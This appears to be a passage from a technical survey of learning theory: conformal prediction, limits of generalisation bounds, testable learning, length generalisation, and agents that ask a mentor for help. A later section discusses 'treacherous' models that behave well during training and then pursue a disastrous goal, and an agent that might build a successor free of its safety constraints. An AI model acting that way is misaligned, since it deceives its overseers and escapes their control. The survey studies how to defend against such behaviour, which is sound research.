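Their main method is a version of the unanimity rule. The learner considers every pair of distributions that could have produced its data, and accepts an input only if it could not be foreign under any of them. If a gap of at least τ separates the known and foreign regions, the learner accepts everything within τ of a training example. If the known region is convex, it accepts everything inside the smallest convex shape that contains the examples. It never accepts a foreign input, and it accepts more of the known inputs as it sees more examples.

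A finite VC dimension is enough for PAC learning but not here. Garov and Chaudhuri find a case that is unlearnable even though a suitably adapted version of the dimension is 1.

They suggest that practical detectors may work as well as they do because real data and the usual benchmarks have favourable properties of this kind. Photographs of different subjects in different styles may well be separated by a gap, at least in a trained network's internal representation. Even with a gap, a learner can need a very large number of examples. With ten features, a cube with sides of 10τ contains ten billion smaller cubes with sides of τ, and a learner that accepts only what is close to an example may need examples in most of them.

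## Average-case guarantees and a learner's measure of its own error

Reliable learning and PQ learning require a hypothesis class that contains the target function, but conformal prediction needs no hypothesis class. It takes any predictive model, however inaccurate, and replaces each prediction with a set of answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, use the example of a doctor who wants to tell patients how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. The simplest version of the method, split conformal prediction, has four steps:

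1. Fit a model to one part of the data.
2. Take 99 patients whom the model has not seen, and give each a score for how badly the model's prediction fits the outcome. Here the score is the gap between the predicted and the actual fall in blood pressure.
3. Sort the scores and find the 90th smallest, for example 3 mmHg.
4. For a new patient, output every outcome that would have a score no larger than this. If the model predicts a fall of 12 mmHg, the output is the range from 9 to 15.

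The range contains the true outcome with probability at least 90 per cent. The proof is to rank the new patient's score together with the other 99. If the patients are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. It therefore has a 90 per cent chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the range contains the true outcome. Ties can only raise this probability.

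With *n* held-out examples and a permitted error rate of α, the cut-off is the score whose rank is (1 − α)(*n* + 1), rounded up. If this rank is larger than *n*, the set must include every possible answer. A 99 per cent guarantee therefore needs at least 99 held-out examples to be useful.

Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable, but exchangeable data need not be independent. According to *A tutorial on conformal prediction* (2007), two coin tosses are exchangeable if heads followed by tails is as probable as tails followed by heads. This holds when someone picks one of several biased coins at random and tosses it twice, even though the first toss gives information about the second.

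Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) stress in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that the guarantee holds even for a model that fits the data very badly, though such a model produces large sets. The method also works for labels, where the score can be one minus the probability the model gives a label. A cat classifier then outputs a set containing "cat", "not a cat", both or neither, and a set with both labels amounts to "I don't know".

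In this field, "coverage" means the share of cases in which the set contains the truth, not the share of inputs that the learner answers. Coverage of 90 per cent doesn't mean that 90 per cent of definite answers are right. If half of all photographs get both labels, those sets can't be wrong. All the errors then fall on the other half, where one in five sets may be wrong.

The 90 per cent is also an average over possible choices of the 99 held-out patients, but a doctor will normally use one group for all later patients. Colombo (2026), in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*, quotes a bound for this case, under which the probability that coverage falls below 1 − α − γ is at most e^(−2*n*γ²). With 99 held-out patients, the doctor can be 95 per cent confident that coverage is at least 78 per cent. With 10,000, this rises to almost 89 per cent.

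### Groups and individuals

The guarantee can fail for an entire group of patients. Suppose one patient in ten is under 25. The doctor's ranges could be wrong for all of them and right for everyone else, and the coverage would still be 90 per cent. Barber and colleagues point out that a patient given inaccurate information would take no comfort in another patient's information being very precise.

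A stronger guarantee would give 90 per cent coverage at each input, whatever the distribution. Vladimir Vovk, in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012), and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, working separately, proved that no useful method can provide this. If the features vary continuously, so that no two patients are exactly alike, a method that meets the guarantee must produce ranges with infinite average width at almost every input.

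The reason resembles the twin-targets argument in the no-free-lunch theorems. Take a new patient with particular measurements. In another possible world, patients within a tiny distance of those measurements react in some extreme way, and everyone else reacts as before. If the distance is small enough, the training data will almost certainly be the same in both worlds. A method that has to be right 90 per cent of the time in the second world must therefore usually include the extreme reaction in its range, and the same applies to every other possible reaction. One method meets the condition by ignoring the data and outputting "any number at all" nine times out of ten and an empty set the tenth time.

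Barber and colleagues asked whether it would help to weaken the condition to, say, 90 per cent coverage within every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population. Running the ordinary method at 99 per cent meets this condition, because a group of that size with more than 10 per cent errors would by itself push the overall error rate above 1 per cent. This makes the ranges much wider, but the researchers proved that no method that meets the condition can make them substantially narrower on average. The condition applies to every possible group, including groups that nobody could pick out beforehand, such as one made up largely of the patients whose ranges are wrong.

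Useful guarantees are possible for groups chosen in advance. The doctor can hold out 99 patients under 25 and 99 older ones, and calculate a separate cut-off for each group. If groups overlap, Barber and colleagues give each patient the widest range calculated for any sufficiently large group that includes that patient. This works well when the family of groups has a low VC dimension compared with the number of held-out patients in the smallest group. But someone has to know which groups matter, and each must already be in the data, so a hospital can't calculate a cut-off for patients with a disease it has never seen.

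The ordinary guarantee implies a minimum coverage for most inputs. Colombo shows that if overall coverage is at least 1 − α, then for any δ, at least a share 1 − δ of inputs have coverage of at least 1 − α/δ. If overall coverage is 90 per cent, at least half of the inputs have coverage of at least 80 per cent, and at least four fifths have coverage of at least 50 per cent. For the worst tenth, the bound is zero, as in the example of the patients under 25.

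A second bound improves on the first if coverage varies little from input to input. In tests on four datasets with a target of 95 per cent, Colombo estimated the variance of coverage at between 0.007 and 0.015. If the variance is 0.01, the second bound gives coverage of at least 65 per cent for at least nine tenths of inputs, while the first gives only 50 per cent. These estimates of variance are rough, because each local coverage is an average over only a few neighbouring examples. On the dataset of about 2,000 American communities, the method uses about five neighbours, so chance alone would produce a variance of about 0.0095, which is as large as the values measured there. The second bound also needs a limit on the estimation error at every input, which no one can obtain without assumptions about the distribution.

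### When the data shift

Conformal prediction fails if new patients differ systematically from the held-out ones, because a new patient's score is then no longer equally likely to take each place in the ranking. There are three main ways to correct for this.

One method applies when only the mix of inputs changes. Suppose patients under 25 make up 10 per cent of the held-out group but 50 per cent of future patients. When working out the cut-off, the doctor can give each young held-out patient a weight of 5 and each older one a weight of 5/9. Angelopoulos and colleagues cover this and other weighted methods in their textbook. The doctor has to know how much more or less common each kind of patient has become, and the cut-off now depends mainly on a few young patients. Reweighting can't help with a kind of patient missing from the held-out group.

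A second repair is for gradual drift. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) gives more weight to recent examples and offers a guarantee that weakens as the data depart from exchangeability. *Group Permutation Testing in Linear Model* (2026) explains that how much the guarantee weakens depends on the total variation distance between the whole dataset and a copy in which the new example is swapped with an old one.

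Suppose one patient arrives each day, independently of the others, and the distribution shifts by at most 0.001 in total variation distance per day. If the doctor uses the last 99 patients, weighted equally, the guarantee falls from 90 to about 80 per cent. If the doctor uses only the last 19, it falls only to about 88 per cent, but the cut-off is the 18th smallest of 19 scores, which varies a lot by chance. In both cases, the doctor has to assume the rate of drift without proof.

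The third repair drops all assumptions about the data, but the learner must see the true outcome after every prediction. It widens its range after a miss and narrows it slightly after a hit. For example, it can add 0.9 mmHg to the margin on each side after a miss and subtract 0.1 mmHg after a hit, so the changes cancel out if there is one miss for every nine hits. If no prediction can be off by more than 30 mmHg, the margin always stays between −0.1 and 30.9 mmHg. Over 1,000 patients, the miss rate is therefore within 3.1 percentage points of 10 per cent, even if an adversary picks the patients. But the guarantee covers only the long-run miss rate, which would also be 10 per cent if the learner kept giving nine unlimited ranges followed by an empty one.

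### Measuring error with and without fresh data

Conformal prediction fixes the error rate and lets the size of its prediction sets vary. One can also leave a classifier unchanged and measure its error rate on a held-out test set. If it mislabels 50 of 1,000 test examples, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for its true error rate is 5 per cent plus or minus 1.4 percentage points. The half-width of the interval is 1.96·√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the observed error rate and *n* the number of test examples.

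This formula does not work when the test set produces no errors. A perfect score on 1,000 examples rules out only error rates above about 0.3 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. Ruling out an error rate of one in a million takes a perfect score on about three million examples, and no finite test set can show that the rate is zero.

The interval also applies only to the distribution the test examples came from, so a test set of house cats and dogs gives no information about errors on the lynx.

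Many researchers would like to predict the error from the training data alone, partly because a test set doesn't explain why a model generalises. A generalisation bound adds to the training error a penalty based on some measure of the trained model's complexity. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, compared more than 40 such measures on over 10,000 neural networks, and found that some failed surprisingly while others looked promising. A follow-up, *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020), examined 24 measures across many experimental settings. Each measure had at least one setting in which it always predicted a higher error when the error fell, or a lower error when it rose.

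Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) prove in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* that part of the difficulty is unavoidable for overparameterised learners, which have far more adjustable parameters than training examples. If a class has VC dimension *d* and the training set has at most *d*/2 examples, any estimate of the learner's error based only on the training set and the chosen hypothesis will be off by about 1/8 or more for many combinations of learner and target.

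As in the textbook no-free-lunch theorem, the training set reveals the labels of at most half of the inputs, and the other labels could be anything. If the learner's hypothesis happens to be the true rule, its error is zero. If the remaining labels are coin flips, its error is at least about 1/4. The training set and the hypothesis can be the same in both cases, so the learner's estimate of its error is also the same, and it must be off by at least about 1/8 in one of them.

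Some bounds are still valid despite this. The bound that Goldblum and colleagues used holds for all targets when the data are i.i.d., but it is high for any hypothesis that takes a long program to express, even a perfectly accurate one.

An estimate of a learner's error can improve if it takes the training algorithm into account. For example, if an algorithm ignores its data and always outputs the same hypothesis, its error on the training set is a fair measure of its true error. But Gastpar and colleagues prove that taking the algorithm into account doesn't help in general with algorithms that learn well. Their main example is parity rules, which check whether the number of 1s among certain bits of the input is odd. Any two different parity rules disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so if the correct rule is a parity rule, a learner that outputs one has an error of either zero or 50 per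 cent.

Suppose a learner picks a parity rule from a preferred set whenever one fits the data. With fewer examples than bits, some rule outside that set usually fits too. The learner is completely right if the preferred rule is true and no better than chance if the other one is, but it cannot use the training data to tell which is true. For deterministic learners of this type with at least six examples, any estimate of the error is off by at least 25 percentage points about a third of the time on some targets. In a version with 11 labels, the error is either zero or 91 per cent, and no estimate is guaranteed to identify the right value more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss.

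Gastpar and colleagues sum this up by saying that an algorithm "cannot simultaneously perform well and be certain that it does so". This is true only if the algorithm must judge itself from its training data with no assumption about the target, since a modest test set would show whether the error is zero or 50 per cent. They acknowledge that other researchers may dispute whether their definitions fit real neural networks. They advise anyone who proposes a generalisation bound to state the distributions or algorithms for which it is meant to be tight.

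### Testing a method instead of a model

A test set measures the error of one trained model. A claim such as "this training method works well on medical scans" is about the models the method would produce from other training sets, and is much harder to test.

Luo and Barber (2024), in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, study tests that may run a training algorithm any number of times, on real or invented data, but may not inspect its code. For every algorithm and data distribution, if the algorithm's average error is at or above a given threshold, the test must have a probability of at most α of certifying that the error is below it.

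Suppose the algorithm trains on *n* examples, only *n* + 1 examples are available, and we want to test whether its average error is below 50 per cent. With α at 5 per cent, even a perfect algorithm will pass no more than about 10 per cent of the time. This is because an otherwise perfect algorithm could have a hidden fault, triggered by one rare kind of training example, that makes the trained model wrong on everything. If this kind of example has a 50 per cent chance of turning up in *n* draws, the faulty algorithm's average error is 50 per cent. But there is also about a 50 per cent chance that the available data contain no such example, and then the faulty algorithm looks just like a perfect one. The faulty algorithm therefore passes at least about half as often as the perfect one, and with α at 5 per cent it may pass at most 5 per cent of the time.

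More data helps, but a great deal is needed. No test, including cross-validation, does much better than the simplest one, which splits the data into batches, trains the algorithm on each batch and tests each resulting model on a single new example. Each full training set therefore provides about as much evidence as one test example. Reliably certifying that a perfect algorithm has an average error below 10 per cent takes about 28 times as much data as one training run, and below 1 per cent about 300 times as much.

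An algorithm is stable if removing one training example usually makes little difference to its predictions. Luo and Barber found that the same limits apply to stable algorithms, although they had expected that assuming stability might help. The exception is an algorithm so stable that all its trained models have almost the same error, and then testing one model is enough. These limits affect a system that keeps retraining itself on new data, but someone who trains a single model and uses it unchanged can ignore them.

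### Checking the assumption before certifying the result

Some learning algorithms are fast only under an assumption about the inputs, for instance that they follow a Gaussian distribution. This is common in agnostic learning, where the learner must do nearly as well as the best hypothesis in its class even if the target function is not in the class. If the assumption is false, the algorithm's guarantee no longer holds, and there is no warning of this.

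Rubinfeld and Vasilyan (2022), in *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms*, propose pairing each such learner with a tester. The pair must meet two conditions:

- If the inputs satisfy the assumption, the tester probably accepts.
- For any distribution, it is unlikely that the tester accepts and the learner's error is still more than ε above that of the best hypothesis in the class.

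The model is now called testable learning. All its data come from one distribution, whereas TDS learning applies a similar idea when the training and test data come from different distributions.

A test set cannot replace the tester, because it measures a classifier's error but not how close that error is to the lowest in the class. Suppose ε is 0.01 and the classifier has an error of 25 per cent. The best hypothesis in the class may have an error of 24 per cent, in which case the learner has done its job. Or the class may contain a nearly perfect hypothesis that the learner missed because the inputs weren't Gaussian. The classifier's error rate is the same in both cases, so measuring it can't distinguish them.

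For linear classifiers, Rubinfeld and Vasilyan's tester checks averages of products of features, as some TDS learners do, and rejects the data if these averages differ much from their values under a Gaussian distribution. With *n* features, testing and learning together take time *n* to a power of about 1/ε⁴. Later work reduced the power to about 1/ε², which nearly matches the best learners that don't test the data. This lower power is still about 100 when ε is 0.1, so the method is efficient only in theory.

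For other classes, testing takes far more time than learning. One example is monotone rules on yes-or-no features, where adding a feature can change the answer from "no" to "yes" but never back. With uniformly random inputs, an agnostic learner takes time roughly 2^√*n*, while any tester and learner together need time exponential in *n*. For 100 features, ignoring constants and logarithms, 2^√*n* is about a thousand and 2^*n* is about 10^30.

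The same happens with convex regions and Gaussian inputs. Suppose the inputs come from a long but finite list of points drawn from a Gaussian distribution. A tester that samples only a small part of the list can't distinguish it from the Gaussian itself. With many features, almost every point on the list lies outside the smallest convex region that contains the others, as on the arcs in El-Yaniv and Wiener's example. A convex region can therefore include or exclude each of these points independently, so the labels of some give no information about the rest.

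One remedy is to let the learner ask for the label of any input it chooses. These membership queries can greatly speed up learning when the distribution is known. For rules that depend on only *k* of *n* yes-or-no features, a learner with queries needs about 2^*k* time, multiplied by a polynomial in *n*, while researchers believe a learner with only random examples needs about *n*^*k*. Lange and Qiao (2026), in *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning*, prove that this advantage largely disappears when the learner must also test its assumption about the distribution. If a testable learner with queries takes time *t*, an ordinary learner without queries can learn the same class of rules under the same distribution in time polynomial in *t*.

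The proof works by answering the queries with coin flips. The task is to tell whether a set of labelled examples follows some rule in the class or has random labels. We draw a random function, keep only the examples whose labels agree with it, and use it to answer every query. If the labels were random, the kept inputs still have the right distribution, so the learner must accept, and its hypothesis will be wrong about half the time on new inputs. If the labels followed a rule, the random function matches that rule on every kept input, so the learner must either reject the data or find an accurate hypothesis. We can therefore tell the two cases apart from the outcome, even though the query answers contained no information. Earlier work had shown how to turn a method for telling rule-based labels from random ones into an agnostic learning algorithm.

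This is consistent with the result of Klivans, Patel and colleagues, whose learner used queries to cope with distribution shift. They assumed that a linear classifier labels every input correctly, including inputs far from the data. In agnostic learning, the labels away from the data can be arbitrary, so querying them may reveal nothing useful. Lange and Qiao leave open whether queries can ever make testable learning much faster, and conjecture that they can't.

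### How long the training inputs must be

Language models and many other systems train on sequences up to some length and then have to handle longer ones. In *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, Chen, Ma and Li (2025) ask how long the training inputs must be before a learner is certain to be right at every length. Their assumptions strongly favour the learner. It is given the correct label of every string of zeros and ones up to length *N*, has unlimited computing time, and outputs the simplest rule that fits from a class that contains the true rule.

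The strings needed are short for finite automata, which are machines that read a string one symbol at a time and remember only which of a fixed number of states they are in. If the true rule needs *c* states, a learner can identify it after seeing every string of up to 2*c* − 2 symbols. For example, a two-state automaton can check whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, so a learner can identify this rule from the strings of up to two symbols. For 50 states the length is 98, but there are about 6 × 10^29 binary strings of up to that length.

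No computable bound exists for context-free grammars, which can describe patterns such as correctly nested brackets. For each size of grammar, some finite length is enough, because there are finitely many grammars of that size and any two that describe different languages must disagree on some string. But no program can calculate a sufficient length from the size. If one could, a program could also decide whether any two grammars describe the same language by comparing them on every string up to that length. Logicians have proved that no program can decide this in general.

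Chen and colleagues show that a computable bound on the training length exists exactly when a program can decide whether two descriptions in the class express the same rule. They also show that such a bound exists exactly when a learner that knows an upper limit on the size of the true rule can achieve Gold's finite identification, which requires it to announce a single correct answer. For context-free grammars, the simplest grammar that fits will be correct from some training length onwards, but even a learner that knows the maximum size of the grammar has no general way to tell when it has reached that length.

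They also prove bounds for two small classes of counting programs related to transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. A program in the simpler class might check whether more than half of the symbols in a string are 1s. If its whole-number parameters are no larger than *T*, training strings with length on the order of *T*² are enough. Long strings are necessary because some rules are almost identical. For example, "more than 1/2" and "more than 50/99" first disagree on strings of 99 symbols, when exactly 50 of them are 1s. For the second class, which combines *K* such checks, the bound is *T* raised to a power proportional to *K*.

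## Asking for help when mistakes cannot be undone

A classifier that mislabels one lung scan does not change which scan it sees next, but a robot that takes a wrong turn has to act in a place it may never have seen in training, where it is more likely to go wrong again. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) cites a bound by Ross and Bagnell for a learner that copies a demonstrator over episodes of *T* steps. If the learner errs in a fraction ε of the situations the demonstrator encounters, it may make up to *T*²ε errors per episode when it acts on its own. With 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, that is up to 10 errors per episode, compared with an average of 0.1 if errors did not lead to further errors.

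*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes another problem with learning by trial and error, called "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and no evidence about which is which. Most guarantees in reinforcement learning avoid this problem by assuming that someone resets the agent from time to time, or that it can always return to an earlier state. R-max's optimism about unfamiliar actions, for example, is sensible only if no action does lasting damage. A self-driving car can do lasting damage by causing a fatal crash, however well it drives afterwards.

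Often the agent can't abstain. A car on a motorway, for example, has to do something. But the agent may be able to hand over to a mentor, a person or system that can show it the right action.

### Acting only as far as the plausible models agree

Cohen and colleagues' learner imitates a demonstrator in an environment that never restarts. At each step, it either acts or lets the demonstrator act. It starts with a possibly infinite list of models of the demonstrator, each with a prior weight. A model's actions may be random and may depend on the whole history. The main assumption, realizability, is that one of the models is the demonstrator's true policy. The list could, for example, contain every program that runs in linear time, with more weight on shorter programs.

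The version-space method doesn't work here, because a demonstrator that acts at random can do something that the true model considered unlikely. The imitator therefore uses weights:

1. It updates the weight of each model by Bayes' rule, using only the actions that the demonstrator chose.
2. It ranks the models by weight. It keeps a model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those above it.
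3. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives to that action.
4. It takes each action with this lowest probability, and uses the leftover probability to ask the demonstrator to act.

Suppose a car has four models of its driver, and α is 0.05.

| Model | Weight | Brake | Swerve | Accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
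| C | 0.09 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| D | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The imitator drops model D, whose weight is below 0.05. The lowest probabilities that the other three models assign are 0.7 for braking, 0.1 for swerving and 0 for accelerating. These add up to 0.8, so the imitator asks the driver with probability 0.2. If none of the models acted at random, this method would be the unanimity rule applied to the plausible models.

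If model C is true, the car brakes with a total probability of 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.86, a little more often than the driver would. It never accelerates, because the driver never would. In general, as long as the true model is among those kept, the imitator is at most (1 + the query probability) times as likely as the demonstrator to take any given action, so an action the demonstrator never takes still has zero probability.

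The true model stays in the set of kept models forever with probability at least 1 − α/*w*, where *w* is its prior weight. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) explain why by comparing the inverse of the true model's weight to the price of a stock that never rises on average. The price starts at 1/*w*. If it had more than an α/*w* chance of ever reaching 1/α, an investor could profit on average by buying at the start and selling at 1/α. The chance that the true model's weight ever falls to α is therefore at most α/*w*. A model whose weight is at least α always passes the test in step 2, because all the weights add up to 1. If *w* is one in a million and α is one in 100 million, the true model stays in the set with probability at least 99 per cent.

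A smaller α is therefore safer, but it keeps more models in the set and leads to more queries. Cohen and colleagues prove that the expected sum of the cubed query probabilities over all time is at most |A|(24/*w* + 12)/α³, where |A| is the number of actions. This bound allows infinitely many queries, as long as they become rare. For example, a query probability of 1/√*t* at step *t* would keep the sum of cubes below 3 and lead to about 2,000 queries in the first million steps.

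### Fussy clients and a very loose bound

The researchers tested the imitator on a made-up travel agency, where an employee recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. For each recommendation, she decides whether the restaurant should have vegetarian options, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local dishes and a photogenic interior. Her probability of saying yes is 1/3, 2/3 or 1 for each combination of client and feature, which gives 3¹² possible models of her, or about half a million. A client quits once the recommendations look clearly wrong, for instance if someone who always wants a Michelin star is sent to a restaurant without one.

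With α set to 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator asked for help in 487 ± 53 of 32,768 steps, and no client quit in any of 20 runs. A client needs a recommendation in three steps out of eight, so the imitator asked for help with roughly 4 per cent of the recommendations. In one run, after 1,000 steps, the plausible models still assigned probabilities from 11 to 44 per cent to one combination of features for one client. The imitator itself chose that combination with probability 11 per cent.

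This is much better than the theory guarantees. If all the models start with equal weight, the bound on the sum of cubes is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, which is too large to constrain a run of 32,768 steps. The experiment was also easy in one respect, because the true model was on the list.

Another theorem covers whole courses of events. If something would have been extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge throughout, it is also unlikely with the imitator, as long as the true model stays in the set. With the travel agency's settings, however, the bound is informative only for events whose probability under the demonstrator is below one divided by a number with more than ten billion billion digits, so in practice it covers only events that the demonstrator would never cause.

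Cohen and colleagues acknowledge the main weaknesses. Since α has to be smaller than *w*, the bound on queries grows at least like 1/*w*⁴. If weights halve with each extra bit of program length, the bound becomes 16 times as large when the demonstrator takes one more bit to describe. The researchers don't know whether this bound can be improved. The user also has to choose α without knowing *w*, and the researchers have no general advice on how to estimate *w*.

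### Models that behave well until they don't

Cohen presented this work on the AI Alignment Forum under the title "Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem". The inner alignment problem is that training may produce a model that fits all the training data but pursues a goal other than the intended one, and this shows only later. In the imitator's case, such a treacherous model might predict the demonstrator perfectly for a million steps, so that no data from those steps could distinguish it from the true model, and then recommend something disastrous.

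An imitator that always followed the highest-weighted model would carry out the disastrous action if the treacherous model had the higher prior weight. The cautious imitator also keeps the true model, which gives that action zero probability, so the imitator asks the demonstrator. The answer greatly reduces the treacherous model's weight. In the simplest case, the imitator makes one query for each treacherous model.

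One objection is that there may be far too many treacherous models. If the true model takes 100 bits to describe, up to 2¹⁰⁰ models (about 10³⁰) can have at least as much weight. If each turned treacherous at a different step, the imitator might need a query for each. Cohen and colleagues argue that the worst case is often avoidable by watching the demonstrator first. When many models make wrong predictions early on, the true model's weight grows exponentially. That is a good reply for ordinary wrong models, but treacherous ones are by definition right early on. Whether the worst case is avoided then depends on how much prior weight they have compared with the true model, which the theorems do not establish.

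A more practical objection is that the imitator has to find all the plausible models. Training a neural network normally produces one model, and nothing guarantees that a handful of trained networks would include the true one. The restriction to linear-time programs makes the method computable, but going through all such programs is infeasible. The paper's title is fair for an idealised Bayesian learner whose candidate models include the true one, but not for a trained network.

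### Advice that carries over to similar situations

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) does not use a prior. It assumes "local generalisation", which means that the mentor's advice for one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Using that advice in the new situation, instead of what the mentor would choose there, changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most *L* times the distance between the two situations.

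A doctor's advice about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray usually holds for a 3.1 mm spot too. But if the risk jumps at 3 mm, the assumption that similar cases need similar advice may fail when the description records only the size in millimetres. A better description would have to represent the two spots as very different.

In each round, the agent's payoff is its probability of avoiding catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The goal is to maximise the product of the payoffs, which is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round. With a payoff of 0.999 in every round, the chance of avoiding catastrophe for 1,000 rounds is only 37 per cent. The agent never sees these payoffs, because in reality people see only whether a disaster has happened. It can learn only by asking the mentor. The regret is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. Plaut and colleagues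 want both the regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help to approach zero as the number of rounds grows.

In general this is impossible. Suppose situations are random points on a line from 0 to 1, which an adversary has divided into 30,000 equal sections. In each section one of two actions is right, chosen independently of the other sections, so advice about one section doesn't help in the others. The right action is always safe. The wrong one is safe at the edges of the section, but in the middle it causes a catastrophe with probability 1/60,000 when *L* = 1.

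An agent that asks 1,000 questions in a million rounds learns about at most 1,000 sections. In the other 29,000 it can only guess, so it makes about 480,000 mistakes. Each mistake carries an average catastrophe risk of 1/120,000, but together they leave the agent with about a 2 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe, whereas the mentor would certainly have avoided it. Unless the agent keeps asking in a fixed share of rounds, the adversary can push the agent's chance towards zero by choosing the number of sections to suit the number of rounds.

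The adversary needs a mentor whose policy can be arbitrarily complicated. Plaut and colleagues get a positive result by assuming that the policy belongs to a known class that is learnable online. It is enough for the class to have a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension if the inputs are "smooth". With smooth inputs, the adversary picks a distribution for each input but can't concentrate it too much on any small region.

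The algorithm combines two methods. The first is a standard online learner called Hedge, which limits the number of mistakes. It gives each candidate policy a weight, lowers the weights of those that disagree with the mentor's answers, and proposes an action. The second is a similarity check, which limits how dangerous each mistake can be. The agent takes the proposed action only if the mentor has recommended it in a similar enough situation, and otherwise asks for help. It also asks occasionally at random so that Hedge has answers to learn from.

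The rates are good only when a few numbers are enough to describe a situation. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the formulas for a million rounds give about 100,000 queries and a regret of 0.01 with one dimension, but 720,000 queries and a regret of 0.52 with ten.

The agent doesn't need to know *L*, but it must be able to measure how far a new situation is from earlier ones. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of out-of-distribution inputs, which nobody has. The assumption is hard to drop, because if every departure from the mentor's choice could be fatal, the agent would have to avoid all mistakes. Plaut and colleagues prove that this is impossible even with smooth inputs and a finite VC dimension.

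### Earning rewards as well as surviving

An agent that only avoids disaster may be useless. The 2024 paper left open whether an agent could also earn nearly as much reward as its mentor in a world with irreversible actions and no resets, while asking for help less and less often. The 2025 paper by Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues shows that it can, under similar assumptions.

They measure regret by running the mentor and the agent separately from the same starting point. Many earlier definitions compare the agent only with the best it could do from wherever it has ended up. An agent that has entered Hell does well by that standard, because all its actions there are equally bad.

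The same algorithm works unchanged. Since the agent never uses the payoffs, its guarantee against catastrophe holds for every suitable payoff function at once. Plaut and colleagues therefore define payoffs in terms of the agent's chances of ending up in worse states than the mentor would. They prove that if rewards also satisfy local generalisation, the lost reward over *T* steps is at most *T* + 1 times the bound on catastrophe. In one dimension, the queries and the lost reward are each about 32,000 in a million steps, again ignoring constants. In ten dimensions, each is about 530,000, so the agent still asks for help on more than half of the steps.

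These agents aim only to match their mentor. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) had already shown that an agent can do better than its adviser. At each step, the agent either acts or lets the adviser act for it. The adviser never enters a trap (a state from which good performance is no longer possible) and has some chance of taking the best action. If the adviser picks one of ten safe routes to work at random each day, an imitator would learn to do the same. Kosoy's agent can learn that all ten are safe, find the fastest and take it every day.

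The agent uses a variant of posterior sampling, in which a learner picks a hypothesis at random, with the probability it currently assigns to that hypothesis, and acts as if it were true. A separate routine decides which actions to delegate. Kosoy's analysis requires finitely many hypotheses, states and actions. Plaut and colleagues object that an agent in a finite world could eventually ask about every state, whereas a real agent never sees exactly the same state twice.

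*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent with a prior over all environments that a program can simulate, including random ones. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its prior also allows a reward of −*L*, where *L* is large. Once the agent has learnt to expect good rewards, it has little to gain from trying something new and a great deal to lose. It hands control to a mentor whenever its expected future reward falls to −1 or below. With *L* = 999, a 0.2 per cent chance of permanent disaster is enough to make it hand over.

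The safety proof relies on the prior being broad. For any event that has never happened, the prior includes an environment that behaves exactly like the true one until the event and then gives a reward of −*L* forever. No data from before the event can count against this environment. It keeps a fair amount of weight if the event is simple, meaning that it takes few bits to describe. If *L* is large enough, the agent will never be the first to cause the event.

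*L* must be at least about 10³⁰ times an unknown constant to cover an event that takes 100 bits to describe. The bound on how often the agent hands over to the mentor for safety grows in proportion to *L*, so protection against complicated disasters may take up a great deal of the mentor's time.

The agent also hands control to a mentor at random times so that it can learn from its mentors. It eventually does at least about as well as the best of them, but this can take a very long time. At the millionth step, a random handover begins with a probability of one in 100. If the agent discounts future rewards by 1 per cent per step, each handover at that point lasts about 230 steps, so a mentor is still in charge about 70 per cent of the time.

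Ebtekar and Cohen list several other limitations. No program can run the agent exactly. The agent can't tell good novelty from bad, so it may never achieve anything simple to describe that its mentors can't. It might also build a successor without the handcuffs, and a mentor who takes over later might be unable to stop that successor.

### What the mentor has to be like

| Method | Assumption about the mentor | How well the learner can do in the long run |
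|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | The mentor's policy is on the learner's list | About as well as the mentor |
| Plaut and colleagues | The policy is fixed and belongs to a known, learnable class, and its advice carries over to similar situations | About as well as the mentor |
| Kosoy | The mentor never enters a trap and sometimes takes the best action | As well as possible |
| Ebtekar and Cohen | No mentor ever causes the disaster in question | At least about as well as the best mentor |

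The methods in the first two rows don't require a safe mentor, but if the mentor is unsafe, the learner inherits the mentor's risks. In all the methods, the mentor only has to know what to do when in charge, and doesn't have to recognise every dangerous proposal. Knowing what to do is usually easier than checking someone else's plan.

Ebtekar and Cohen note, however, that their guarantee depends on mentors avoiding disaster in situations that other policies' actions have created. This can be a lot to ask. For example, a driver who takes the wheel one second before a collision may have no safe action left.

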